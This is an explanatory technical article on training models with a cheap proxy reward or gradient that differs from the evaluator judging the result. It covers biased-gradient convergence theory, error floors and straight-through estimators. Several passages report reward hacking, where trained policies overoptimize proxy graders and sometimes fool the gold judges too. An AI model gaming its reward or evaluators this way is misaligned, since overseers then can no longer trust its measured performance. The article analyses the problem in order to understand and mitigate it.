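# When the model that supplies training gradients is not the model that judges the result

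## The two roles: guiding training and judging results

Machine-learning systems mostly learn by gradient descent. A computer works out which small changes to the system's internal numbers would improve a score, makes those changes, and repeats this many thousands of times. The score used in training often differs from the one used to judge the final result. For example, a developer can train a medical chatbot using scores from a small, cheap grading model, then have much stronger models or doctors grade the result.

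The *evaluator* is the model or procedure whose judgement counts as the outcome. The *proxy* is the cheaper model, rule or learned predictor that supplies the training gradient. Some papers call the evaluator a "gold reward model" or "reference panel", and the proxy a "surrogate" or "training verifier". In a typical example, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to answer medical and science questions. In half of their main runs, the small commercial model GPT-4o-mini marked the answers during training. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked answers only for evaluation.

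### Parameters, gradients and rewards

A neural network's behaviour depends on its *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside it, which we write together as θ. An *objective* is a function that maps θ to a single number measuring how well or badly the system does. It is called a loss if training should lower it and a reward if training should raise it. We write the evaluator's loss as f(θ) and its reward as J(θ) = −f(θ), so lowering f is the same as raising J. A hat marks the proxy's versions, f̂ and Ĵ.

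The *gradient* ∇f(θ) is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving how fast f changes when that parameter rises a little. *Gradient descent* moves every parameter a short way downhill:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇f(θₖ)

where k counts the updates and η is the step size. Take a system with one parameter and f(θ) = ½(θ − 3)². The slope at θ is θ − 3. Starting from θ = 5 with η = ½, the updates give 4, then 3.5, then 3.25, closing in on 3, where the slope is zero and movement stops. A setting where the gradient is zero is a *stationary point*. For a real network the computer finds the slopes by *backpropagation*: it starts at the loss and works backwards through the calculation one operation at a time, multiplying slopes as it goes. It normally does this on a small batch of examples, so each gradient is a noisy estimate.

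A *policy* is a system that chooses its outputs with certain probabilities. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability π_θ(y) to every possible response y to a prompt. A *reward model* takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, r. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the usual way to build one. People compare pairs of responses, and training adjusts the reward model to raise the probability it assigns to the human choice, σ(r_winner − r_loser). The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Only the difference between rewards matters here, so adding 100 to every reward would not change these probabilities. When a reward model is the evaluator, J(θ) is the average of r over the responses that the policy writes, and Ĵ(θ) is the same average with the proxy's r̂ in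 place of r.

*KL divergence* measures how far the trained policy has moved from the starting policy. It is the average, over the trained policy's own responses, of log(π_θ(y)/π_start(y)), and it is zero when the two policies are identical. If the trained policy is ten times as likely as the starting policy to write each of its responses, the divergence is log 10, about 2.3. Developers often subtract a multiple β of the divergence from the reward because, as Murphy notes, a policy can overfit to the reward function. The experiments in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) use β = 0.005. The penalty also changes where training settles, since at some point moving further from the starting policy would increase the penalty more than the proxy reward.

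### Three ways a proxy supplies a gradient

**Differentiating through the proxy.** If every operation between the parameters and the proxy's score has a usable derivative, backpropagation can run from the score through the proxy into the policy. This produces a *pathwise gradient*. *CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a text-to-video generator this way. The generator starts from random noise and removes it in steps to produce a latent, a compressed code for the video that a separate decoder turns into pixels. The proxy is a reward model that scores the latent directly, without the decoder. Its gradient flows back through the last denoising step into the generator's parameters. Benchmark measures of video quality serve as the evaluator. Over 1,000 training steps against a frozen reward model, the proxy's score rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while the benchmark's score for imaging quality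 fell from 67.91 to 64.23.

**Using only the proxy's scores.** The *score-function gradient* treats the proxy as a black box. Its derivation is short. Ĵ(θ) is the sum, over all possible responses, of π_θ(y) r̂(y). Only the factor π_θ(y) depends on θ, and its gradient equals π_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y). Hence

∇Ĵ(θ) = E[ r̂(y) ∇log π_θ(y) ]

where E is the average over responses that the policy samples. The proxy enters as a plain number, and nobody needs to know how r̂ would change if the response changed slightly. In practice the policy writes some responses, the proxy scores them, and the update makes the better ones likelier.

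In the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, each prompt comes with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria. The proxy marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of favourable marks, between 0 and 1. They train with GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

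Some methods replace part of backpropagation, the process of working backwards from the score, though the score itself can be exactly right. They are useful because some operations have no useful slope. Rounding, for example, turns both 0.3 and 0.31 into 0, so the slope is zero and no learning signal gets through. A *straight-through estimator* is a rule that uses a slope of 1 instead. A *synthetic gradient* is a small extra network's prediction of what backpropagation would have returned.

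Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) used a simple rule of this kind in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, where they trained an image generator that removes noise in 50 steps. Backpropagation through all 50 is possible, but one variant inserts a "stop-gradient" before the last K steps, which makes the computer treat the half-finished image at that point as a fixed constant. The reward stays the same, but the gradient leaves out everything the earlier steps contributed. Surprisingly, this helped, as full backpropagation could make the gradients explode, and K = 1 gave the best reward for the computing time. This finding is about how fast the reward rises, and doesn't establish where training with the shortened gradient would eventually converge.

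Pathwise gradients carry much more information per sample than scores do, because they give a slope for every dimension of the output instead of a single number. Clark and colleagues used them to maximise the scores of an aesthetic-quality classifier more than 200 times faster than earlier reinforcement-learning algorithms, which used only scores. But training this way requires the proxy's slopes to be right as well as its scores.

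### How far the evaluator takes part

The least involved evaluators score only the finished system, though even they may have influenced training earlier. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the proxy reward models are as small as the policies, between 1 and 3 billion parameters. For the smaller policies on a summarisation task, the evaluator is a reward model with 8 billion parameters. That evaluator also labelled all the preference data in those runs, so the proxy is in effect a smaller copy of it, made before the policy's training began.

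Developers can also use the evaluator to choose among *checkpoints*, the copies of a system that they save during training. In one run in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the policy's rating by its own proxy rose from 1808.3 to 1971.5 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating by the gold evaluator fell from 802.8 to 501.5. (The two scales are separate, so only the directions are comparable.) A developer who relied on the proxy would keep the checkpoint from step 460, even though the gold evaluator rated the one from step 320 higher. To use the evaluator this way, developers need to score the policy regularly during training. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, for example, the policy answers 500 evaluation prompts every 10 steps, and all the reward models, including the gold ones, score the answers. However, this method can only select the best of the policies that training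 on the proxy's gradients produced.

An evaluator that enters the updates can change the path itself. Woodworth, Mishchenko and Bach (2023), in *Two Losses Are Better Than One*, give an algorithm of this type. At each update it takes a single noisy gradient g of the evaluator's loss and then chooses the next θ by approximately minimising

f̂(θ) + ⟨g − ∇f̂(θₖ), θ − θₖ⟩ + ‖θ − θₖ‖²/(2η)

The first term is the proxy's loss. The second replaces the proxy's slope at the current point θₖ with the evaluator's slope g. The third keeps the step short. So the evaluator sets the local direction, the proxy contributes its curvature (how the slope changes nearby), and most of the computation uses the proxy, which takes less compute to evaluate. If f̂ is zero everywhere, the formula reduces to ordinary gradient descent on f with noisy gradients.

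### Why developers split the roles

Cost is the most common reason for using different models to guide training and judge results. Mahmoud and colleagues trained on 12,519 medical prompts for five passes. With eight answers per prompt, a common group size for GRPO, a run of that length needs about 500,000 graded answers. Before training, they compared candidate graders with the majority vote of their three-model panel. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92.1% of medical criteria, and GPT-4o-mini on 82.9%. GPT-OSS-120B is also substantially more expensive to run, and they say this is part of the reason weak graders remain a common choice.

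Sometimes the obstacle is time or access. Woodworth and colleagues mention robots, where computing the gradient might require waiting for a physical machine to carry out the policy, with some risk of damage. A simulator is faster and safer. They also mention personal data that cannot legally be used to compute gradients, and synthetic data could replace it.

Other evaluators give scores but no usable gradient. The strongest automatic judges of images are vision-language models, which read a picture and write text about it. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that producing text involves discrete choices, which often make it impractical to pass a gradient back through the judge. Physical simulations raise the same problem. According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024), anyone who wants to backpropagate a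 reward from a black-box simulation must first learn a differentiable stand-in, even when the simulation's feedback is accurate. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes one such stand-in, LaSRO, which learns a differentiable reward on the latents of fast image generators.

Even if the simulation has no gradient, a developer can train on it directly, without a proxy, because the score-function gradient needs only scores. Learning is slower that way, so the developer chooses between an accurate signal that carries little information per sample and a proxy gradient that carries more but may point the wrong way.

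### The central question

Let ĝ(θ) be the gradient that training uses. The *gradient bias* is the average of ĝ(θ) minus the evaluator's gradient ∇f(θ). Unlike noise, which changes direction from batch to batch and largely averages out, bias pushes the same way every time. If training settles, it does so where the average of ĝ is zero, which may be where f is lowest, near that point, or somewhere else.

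All three answers are possible even with one parameter. Keep f(θ) = ½(θ − 3)² and start again from θ = 5.

- With f̂(θ) = 5(θ − 3)² + 100, the proxy's scores are badly off, yet training still stops at 3, the evaluator's optimum.
- With f̂(θ) = ½(θ − 3.2)², training stops at 3.2. The remaining distance of 0.2 is an *error floor*: no amount of further training with this gradient removes it.
- With f̂(θ) = ½(θ + 10)², training heads for −10. With small steps it passes 3 on the way, so the evaluator's loss first falls to zero and then climbs, while the proxy's loss falls throughout. The stretch after 3 is *overoptimization*, in which the proxy's score still improves and the evaluator's gets worse.

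Real networks complicate this in two ways. First, their losses have many stationary points, and even the evaluator's exact gradient may not lead to the best one, so it is often fairer to compare the result with the point that training on f itself would have reached. Second, a gradient produced by a rule or a learned predictor may not be the gradient of any function. There may then be only ĝ and no f̂, so the convergence conditions concern the size and direction of the gradient error, not the accuracy of the proxy's scores.

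Even if training reaches the evaluator's optimum, the evaluator may be wrong. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses r* for what developers actually want, which nobody observes directly, and defines the "proxy gap" as r* minus the reward used in training. An evaluator is usually another approximation to r*, better than the proxy but still fallible. Mahmoud and colleagues treat their panel as a stronger reference, not as ground truth, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes training runs in which the policy's outputs fooled the gold judge too.

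## How much gradient error training can tolerate

Gradient descent can work with a wrong gradient because many directions other than the steepest one also lower the evaluator's loss. Whether training reaches the evaluator's optimum depends mostly on the gradient error late in training, when the evaluator's own gradient becomes small.

Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, give a convenient way to describe the error. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which means gradient descent with noisy estimates.) They write the gradient used in training as

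ĝ(θ) = ∇f(θ) + b(θ) + noise

where ∇f is the evaluator's gradient, b is the gradient bias, and the noise averages to zero. Two constants limit the bias:

‖b(θ)‖² ≤ m‖∇f(θ)‖² + ζ², for every θ, with 0 ≤ m < 1

The double bars mean the length of a vector. The constant m is the *relative bias*, and its term shrinks to zero as the evaluator's gradient does. The constant ζ (zeta) is the *additive bias*, which can remain even where that gradient is zero.

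Ajalloeian and Stich also assume that f is *smooth*, meaning that if the parameters move a distance d, the gradient changes by at most L × d, for some constant L. Without such a limit, the gradient at the current point would give no information about the loss one step away.

### From one step to an error floor

Leave the noise out for a moment and take a step size η of at most 1/L. Smoothness then limits the loss after one step:

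f(θₖ₊₁) ≤ f(θₖ) − η⟨∇f, ∇f + b⟩ + (η/2)‖∇f + b‖²

The angle brackets are the inner product: multiply matching entries of the two vectors and add up the results. Expanding both terms makes the cross terms cancel, which leaves

f(θₖ₊₁) ≤ f(θₖ) − (η/2)(‖∇f‖² − ‖b‖²)

So a step lowers the evaluator's loss whenever the bias is shorter than the evaluator's gradient, whichever way the bias points. Putting in the limit on b gives

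f(θₖ₊₁) ≤ f(θₖ) − (η/2)(1 − m)‖∇f‖² + (η/2)ζ²

Now add up this inequality over T steps. The intermediate losses cancel, and the total fall cannot exceed f(θ₀) − f*, where f* is the lowest possible loss. Rearranging, and putting the noise back in with average squared length at most v, gives

average of ‖∇f‖² ≤ 2(f(θ₀) − f*)/(ηT(1 − m)) + ηLv/(1 − m) + ζ²/(1 − m)

Longer training shrinks the first term, and smaller steps shrink the second. Neither affects the third, which is the error floor. Relative bias creates no floor by itself, but it raises the one that additive bias creates. With ζ² = 1, the floor is 1 for m = 0, 2 for m = 0.5 and 10 for m = 0.9.

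No proof can lower this floor without further assumptions. Ajalloeian and Stich construct a training gradient that satisfies the limit on b but equals zero at a point where ‖∇f‖² is exactly ζ²/(1 − m), so training that starts there stays there.

Noise can hide the effect of gradient bias on the level at which the loss stops falling. One experiment added a constant to every gradient of a ten-parameter least-squares problem. Even a small constant raised that level when the gradients had no noise, but it made little difference when they did, because the noise already kept the loss higher. A developer may therefore notice the bias only after cutting the step size or using larger batches. *Wall-Clock Complexity for Zeroth-Order Optimization with Tunable Oracle Fidelity* (2026) notes that averaging a batch of B estimates divides the variance by B but leaves the bias unchanged.

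This floor concerns the slope of the evaluator's loss, while developers care about the loss itself. The *Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition*, ‖∇f‖² ≥ 2μ(f − f*) for some positive μ, connects the two. The further the loss is above its minimum, the steeper it must be, so it is flat only at its minimum. Under this condition, the excess loss f − f* shrinks by a fixed fraction per step until it nears ζ²/(2μ(1 − m)) plus a noise term that smaller steps reduce.

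### A worked example

In a one-parameter example, the evaluator's loss is f(x) = x²/2 and the proxy's loss is f̂(x) = (x − 1)²/2. Their gradients are x and x − 1, so the bias is −1 everywhere, which means m = 0 and ζ = 1. Training on the proxy ends at x = 1, where the evaluator's loss is 0.5 above its minimum. This equals the theoretical floor, ζ²/(2μ(1 − m)), because μ = 1 here.

For comparison, the gradient 0.4x has a bias of −0.6x, so m = 0.36 and ζ = 0. The table shows x when training starts from x = 4 with η = ½.

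| Updates | Exact gradient, x | Proxy gradient, x − 1 | Scaled gradient, 0.4x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 1.375 | 2.048 |
| 6 | 0.063 | 1.047 | 1.049 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 1.003 | 0.429 |
| 20 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.046 |

The proxy is ahead of the scaled gradient for six updates, then makes almost no further progress, while the scaled gradient keeps approaching 0.

*Stochastic Gradients under Nuisances* (2025) lists several ways to measure bias, including the distance between the two minimizers and the size of the gradient error. These measures can give very different results. The proxy's gradient error is 1 everywhere, and its minimizer is off by 1. The scaled gradient's error grows without limit as x grows, but it still leads to the right minimizer.

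### What zero additive bias requires

If ζ = 0 and m is below 1, there is no error floor. But this is a very strong condition, as two lines show:

- If ∇f(θ) = 0, then ‖b(θ)‖² ≤ 0, so the average training gradient is zero too.
- If ∇f(θ) + b(θ) = 0, then ‖∇f(θ)‖² = ‖b(θ)‖² ≤ m‖∇f(θ)‖², and since m is below 1, ∇f(θ) must be zero.

The proxy and the evaluator must therefore have exactly the same stationary points. If the proxy's minimum is at 0.001 and the evaluator's is at 0, the condition fails, because at x = 0 the proxy has a slope and the evaluator has none. An exact match is extremely unlikely for a separately trained reward model and a policy with billions of parameters, so a small ζ is a more realistic hope.

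The condition does hold naturally when someone starts from the evaluator's own gradient and then degrades it. Computers that train a network together, for example, can save communication by sending only the k largest of a gradient's d entries. The missing entries make up at most a fraction 1 − k/d of its squared length, so m = 1 − k/d and ζ = 0. Ajalloeian and Stich tried this on ResNet18, an image classifier, keeping just 1% of the entries. The training error still reached the same level as with full gradients, though more slowly. (They also used momentum, which their theorem doesn't cover.)

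Relative bias can require smaller steps. In *Worst-case convergence analysis of relatively inexact gradient descent on smooth convex functions*, Vernimmen and Glineur (2025) consider errors of at most δ times the length of the true gradient, so that m = δ². They prove that on convex functions, which never curve downwards, training converges for any δ below 1 if the step size is below 2/((1 + δ)L). Above that limit it can fail. For δ = 0.2, the limit is about 1.67/L. Errors of this size hardly changed the worst-case speed of convergence with steps of 1/L, but greatly reduced it with steps of 1.65/L, even though exact gradient descent converges faster with the larger steps.

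### Bounded bias can still make training diverge

An error floor on the gradient does not always limit the loss. Ajalloeian and Stich show this with the Huber loss, where h(x) = x²/2 + ½ when x is between −1 and 1, and h(x) = |x| elsewhere. Suppose training uses the gradient h′(x) − 2, so the bias is −2 everywhere and ζ² = 4. The slope of h never exceeds 1, so the training gradient is always −1 or lower, and every update increases x. Starting from x = 2 with η = ½, x reaches 52 after 100 updates. The loss is then also 52, against a minimum of 0.5, and it keeps rising.

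This is consistent with the theorem, because the squared slope of h is 1 throughout the run, below the floor of 4. On the loss x²/2, the same bias of −2 would do limited harm, because the evaluator's slope grows with x and cancels the bias at x = 2. The slope of the Huber loss stays at 1 however large the loss gets, so it never cancels the bias, and the loss fails the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition for the same reason.

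One remedy is to keep the parameters within a bounded range. *Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves a bound for a smooth convex function of one variable, where training moves the variable back to the edge of an interval of width D whenever it leaves. With small steps and long training, a gradient bias of at most ε leads to an excess loss of at most about 2Dε. For the Huber example restricted to the interval from −5 to 5, this bound is 40. Training actually ends at x = 5 with an excess loss of 4.5, so the bound is loose but finite. *Stochastic Recursive Inclusions under Biased Perturbations* (2026) also relies on bounded parameters to prove that training with a biased gradient ends up near the minimizer.

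A small gradient can also mean that a policy is terrible. Suppose a policy gives the right answer with probability σ(θ), where σ is the function from the previous section, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The slope of the average reward is σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ)). At θ = −7, the policy is right about 0.09% of the time and the slope is about 0.0009. Judged by gradient length alone, this policy would seem to have nearly converged. Adding a bias of −0.001 to the slope would reverse its sign, so training would make the policy even worse.

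### Why direction matters more than length

The limit on ‖b‖ restricts both the direction and the length of the training gradient, but a wrong length is often easy to fix. *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* (Demidovich, Sokolov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example ĝ = 3∇f. The bias is 2∇f, which would need m = 4, far outside the permitted range. But the direction is correct, and dividing the step size by 3 gives exact gradient descent.

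They replace the limit on the bias with a condition on the inner product:

⟨∇f(θ), E[ĝ(θ)]⟩ ≥ a‖∇f(θ)‖² − c

where E averages over the noise, a is positive and c is zero or more. The left side is positive when the average training gradient is within 90 degrees of the evaluator's. For ĝ = 3∇f, the condition holds with a = 3 and c = 0. A separate condition caps the average squared length of ĝ, though the cap can grow with the excess loss and with ‖∇f‖². This cap determines how small the steps must be. It is no use alone, since −∇f has exactly the right length and leads uphill.

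Demidovich and colleagues prove that their conditions are weaker than all eight earlier sets of assumptions they compare, including that of Ajalloeian and Stich. Training still has a floor, now c/a on the squared gradient and, under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, c/(μa) on the excess loss. Translating the earlier constants gives a = (1 − m)/2 and c = ζ²/2. With these values, the more general proof gives the same floor on the squared gradient as before, ζ²/(1 − m), but a floor on the excess loss that is twice as high.

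Suppose ĝ always has the same length as ∇f but points φ degrees away from it. Then a = cos φ and c = 0, so there is no floor. The number of steps in the guarantee is proportional to 1/cos²φ, so it is 4 times as large at 60 degrees as at 0, and about 3,300 times as large at 89 degrees. In principle, then, training can still reach a stationary point when each step helps very little, as long as φ is fixed below 90 degrees. The proxy in the worked example fails this condition because its gradient has the opposite sign to the evaluator's between x = 0 and x = 1, which training would have to cross to reach the evaluator's optimum.

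### Bias that more computation can reduce

In some problems, the size of the bias depends on how much computation the developer uses. *Stochastic Optimization Algorithms for Problems with Controllable Biased Oracles* (Liu and Davanloo Tajbakhsh, 2026) gives several examples. A policy for an endless task must learn from simulated runs of limited length, and the bias from the missing rewards falls exponentially as the runs get longer. When the loss is a function of an average that the computer must estimate from n samples, the paper's upper limit on the bias falls more slowly, as 1/√n, so reducing that limit to a tenth takes a hundred times as many samples.

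High accuracy is wasteful at the start of training, because early gradients are long and can tolerate more error. Liu and Davanloo Tajbakhsh therefore increase the computation at each step only until the square of the bias limit is at most half the squared length of the observed gradient. Ignoring noise, the error is then at most 71% as long as the observed gradient, so a small enough step still reduces the loss. In effect, the rule makes an additive bias behave like a relative one until the computation per step reaches a preset maximum. In the worst case, the method takes as much computation as using a constant amount at every step. In their experiments, it often used far less than the maximum while training was still some way from a stationary point. The method needs batches of samples because it relies on a noisy estimate of the gradient's length.

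*Wall-Clock Complexity* analyzes the same trade-off for methods that only see approximate values of the loss. It assumes that computing a value with error at most δ takes time proportional to δ^(−γ), where γ = 2 for a simulation that averages random samples. Varying the accuracy during training often saves no more than a constant factor over using one well-chosen accuracy, unless errors at a few steps matter far more than errors elsewhere.

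Accelerated methods, which use past steps to speed up progress, can take longer overall than ordinary gradient descent. On strongly convex problems, where the loss curves upwards by at least μ everywhere, gradient descent multiplies the error in the loss values by about L/μ, and the accelerated version multiplies it by about (L/μ)^1.5. If L/μ is 100, those factors are 100 and 1,000. The accelerated method therefore needs more accurate values, and when γ is above 1, computing them takes more time than the method saves by using fewer steps.

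Training can reach the evaluator's optimum if the gradient bias keeps shrinking towards zero. *Biased Stochastic Gradient Descent under Local Geometry, with Application to Data-Driven LQR* (Song, Weissmann and colleagues, 2026) proves this. The proof requires smoothness, a version of the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition and limits on the gradient error, but only where the loss is below some level J₀, a little above its starting value. At update i, the average bias must shrink at least as fast as i^(−β) and the step size in proportion to i^(−κ), with κ between ½ and 1 and κ + β above 1. The developer can choose a probability, such as 95%, and make the steps small enough that the parameters never leave this region with at least that probability. In those runs, the excess loss goes to zero, on average about as fast as the slower of i^(−κ) and i^(−β).

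Song and colleagues' application, the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), closely resembles training with a proxy. The LQR is a standard control problem in which a policy must keep a noisy system steady at low cost. Policies that fail to stabilise the system have infinite cost, so no assumption about the whole parameter space could hold. In one of their two methods, the program fits a model of the system to data and computes the policy's gradient as if the model were correct. After each update, it collects one more data point and refits the model. The fitted model is the proxy, and the real system's cost is the evaluator. The model's error falls about as 1/√i, so β = ½ and the proxy's bias disappears as the data accumulate. This requires the data to remain informative about every part of the system, which Song and colleagues assume. They leave to future work a proof for the case where the policy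 in training also collects the data.

Scoring more responses with a frozen reward model does not reduce the bias in its gradient. To reduce that bias, the developer needs new information from the evaluator, which can be used, for example, to correct the proxy's gradient, as a later section describes.

### Do real training runs meet the assumptions?

A policy's average reward changes smoothly even when the evaluator marks each criterion only as met or not met, because the probabilities of the policy's responses change gradually. The assumption that one constant L limits the curvature at every setting of a large network is less plausible. *Power of Generalized Smoothness in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) relaxes this assumption by letting the limit grow with the gradient, as L₀ + L₁‖∇f‖. Its analysis allows a bias of length up to ζ and uses *clipping*, which shortens any gradient above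 a set length. Song and colleagues let the limit grow with the loss instead.

The proofs also require the evaluator, but not the proxy, to stay the same throughout training. The one-step inequality involves only the bias at the current step, so a developer can replace the proxy partway through a run as long as each version stays within the limit on b. The sum over steps works because the loss after one step is also the loss before the next, which is no longer true if the developer switches to a new judge model or a new group of human raters between steps.

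The hardest assumption to check is that the limit on the bias holds everywhere training goes. Developers usually test a proxy before training, and they usually test its scores, not its gradients. The agreement rates that Mahmoud and colleagues measured for their graders, for instance, do not provide a value for m or ζ. Comparing gradients only at the start would not be enough either. In the worked example, at x = 4, the evaluator's gradient is 4 and the proxy's is 3, an error of 25%. A developer who took this for purely relative bias would set m to about 0.06 and expect training to reach 0. The scaled gradient 0.4x has a larger error at the same point, 60%, yet training with it does reach 0. The proxy's error rises to 100% only at x = 1, so the developer would have to compare gradients again late in the run. If the bias also grows as the policy moves away from the data the proxy learned from,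 a value of ζ measured at the start will be too low for the rest of training.

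## Straight-through estimators: right direction, wrong stopping point

The straight-through estimator is a common way to train with a gradient known to be wrong. Its training scores are exactly the evaluator's and only the gradient is wrong, so the method is good for studying gradient bias by itself.

Developers need straight-through estimators for networks that contain hard decisions. Take a neuron that outputs h = 1 if its input a is positive and h = 0 otherwise. Like rounding, this step has a slope of zero everywhere except where the output jumps, here at a = 0, where the slope is undefined. Backpropagation therefore sends no learning signal to anything before the neuron, even if raising a above 0 would greatly reduce the loss.

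A straight-through estimator keeps the step when the network computes its output (the forward pass) and replaces the step's slope only when backpropagation runs (the backward pass). In code, a developer can write the neuron's output as

h = s(a) + stop-gradient(step(a) − s(a))

where s is a stand-in with a usable slope, such as s(a) = a. In the forward pass the two copies of s(a) cancel, so h is exactly 0 or 1. In the backward pass the computer treats the second term as a constant, so the slope of h is the slope of s. The evaluator here is the loss of the network with its steps in place, and the proxy is the rule that supplies the slope.

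### Origins, and an early warning

The idea goes back to Frank Rosenblatt's 1957 perceptron, a single-layer network whose learning rule in effect treats the step function as if it had a slope of 1. Geoffrey Hinton extended it to networks with several layers in a 2012 online lecture. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) named it the straight-through estimator in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, and tested it on neurons that control which parts of a network run. Each neuron switched on at random with probability σ(a), and training kept about 10% of the 2,000 neurons on at a time. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the straight-through network had a test error of 1.39%, compared with 1.60% for the best conventional baseline and 1.87% to 1.96% for three other ways of training random neurons.

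The straight-through estimator can have the wrong sign even for a single neuron if the loss is curved. Bengio and colleagues called the estimator "clearly" biased, but said that it has the right sign for a single layer of neurons, with no such guarantee for more layers. For a counterexample with one neuron, suppose the loss is (h − 0.4)², where the output h is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The average loss is 0.36p + 0.16(1 − p) = 0.16 + 0.2p, so its slope in p is 0.2 and the best choice is p = 0. The straight-through estimator instead uses the slope of the loss at the sampled output, 2(h − 0.4), which is 1.2 when h = 1 and −0.8 when h = 0. Its average is 2p − 0.8, which has the wrong sign when p is below 0.4.

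From p = 0.9, training therefore starts in the right direction. But the estimate reaches zero at p = 0.4 and is negative below it, so p settles at 0.4, where the average loss is 0.24 instead of 0.16. The error comes from the slope at h = 0. An output of 0.1 would be better than 0, as that slope implies, but this neuron can output only 0 or 1, and 1 is worse than 0.

*Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) gives the general reason. For a choice among discrete outputs, the true gradient depends on the difference in loss between two outputs. The average straight-through gradient replaces this difference with the slope of the loss at one output times the distance to the other. This is exact if the loss is linear but can be badly off if the loss curves between them.

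### Three substitute slopes

The best-known analysis of when the method converges is *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (Yin, Lyu and colleagues, 2019). It covers a small network whose input consists of M patches, each a list of random numbers from a normal distribution. The network multiplies each patch by the same weight vector, w, and applies the step, so each patch gives a 0 or a 1. It then adds these up, weighted by a second vector, v. The correct answers come from a network of the same shape with weights w* (of length 1) and v*, and training minimises the average squared error.

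For any single input this loss is flat in w, apart from jumps. Averaged over all possible inputs, however, it has a proper slope, because turning w slightly changes the answer for a small share of the inputs. This averaged loss is the evaluator's loss f. Training cannot compute its gradient in w directly, and uses one of three substitutes for the slope of the step:

- Identity: the slope is 1 everywhere.
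- ReLU, the function max(x, 0): the slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones.
- Clipped ReLU, which stops rising at 1: the slope is 1 for inputs between 0 and 1, and 0 elsewhere.

The second layer needs no substitute, and its gradient is correct on average.

Yin and colleagues compute the inner product between the average substitute gradient and the true gradient in w. It is never negative for any of the three substitutes, so on average none of them points against the true gradient. The inner product for the identity is exactly twice that for ReLU, so a developer who looked only at this measure would choose the identity.

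But the loss can also have a bad local minimum, at which w points in exactly the opposite direction to w* and v makes the best of it. There the ReLU and clipped ReLU gradients are zero, so training can settle. The identity gradient generally is not. Its average is

(1/√(2π)) (‖v‖² w/‖w‖ − (v·v*) w*)

For example, when M = 2 and v* = (1, 0), the bad minimum is at v = (−1/3, 2/3), with a loss of 1/6. Since w/‖w‖ = −w*, the bracket is (5/9 − 3/9) w/‖w‖, and the gradient has length 0.089. The gradient points along w, so each update shortens w slightly. The output depends only on the direction of w, so at first the loss does not change. If w starts with length 1 and the step size is 0.1, w passes through zero at the 113th update and reverses direction. The loss then jumps to 1/3, because v was suited to the old direction.

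As in the previous section, smoothness gives an upper bound on the loss after a step. The bound is lower when the update agrees in direction with the true gradient, and it rises with the squared length of the update. For the other two substitutes, ReLU and clipped ReLU, the squared length is at most a constant times the terms that lower the loss, so it shrinks with them and a small enough step size always works. Yin and colleagues prove that the loss then falls at every update until training converges to a saddle point or a minimum, provided w stays away from zero. For the identity, the agreement in direction fades near the bad minimum but the length of the update does not, so no fixed step size is small enough. On a smooth loss, the relative-bias condition would rule out this failure, because it makes the training gradient vanish wherever the true gradient does.

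Leaving a bad minimum may be no great loss, and in this small network the identity estimator can stop at the best solution, w = w* and v = v*, because the two terms in its gradient cancel exactly there. The theory alone therefore doesn't show that the identity estimator drives a network away from good solutions. Yin and colleagues used experiments to test whether it does.

### Driven away from good solutions

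They trained image classifiers whose neurons could output at most 4 different values with 2 bits, or 16 with 4 bits. The weights stayed at full precision and started from networks already trained without this restriction. LeNet-5, a small network, classified handwritten digits. VGG-11 and ResNet-20, which are deeper, sorted the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes. The table gives the validation accuracy in percent.

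| Network | Bits | Identity | ReLU | Clipped ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 2 | 98.49 | 99.24 | 99.23 |
| LeNet-5 | 4 | 98.98 | 99.32 | 99.24 |
| VGG-11 | 2 | 86.58 | 88.69 | 90.92 |
| VGG-11 | 4 | 90.19 | 92.01 | 92.08 |
| ResNet-20 | 2 | 46.52 | 48.05 | 88.39 |
| ResNet-20 | 4 | 54.16 | 86.59 | 91.24 |

On LeNet-5, the choice of straight-through estimator hardly matters. On ResNet-20 with 4 bits, the identity reaches 54.16% accuracy, ReLU 86.59% and clipped ReLU 91.24%. A likely reason is that clipped ReLU has zero slope where a neuron has already reached its highest value, while ReLU and the identity still pass a gradient there.

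These figures could just mean that the identity estimator is bad at finding good solutions. To test whether it could stay at one, Yin and colleagues used the identity to continue training the two 4-bit ResNet-20 networks that ReLU and clipped ReLU had produced, with the same loss function as before. The learning rate (step size) was only 0.00001, yet both networks' training loss and validation error rose significantly within 20 passes through the data. Another 200 passes at the normal learning rates ended at a much worse minimum. With 2-bit neurons, the ReLU estimator also moved away from good solutions, though much more slowly.

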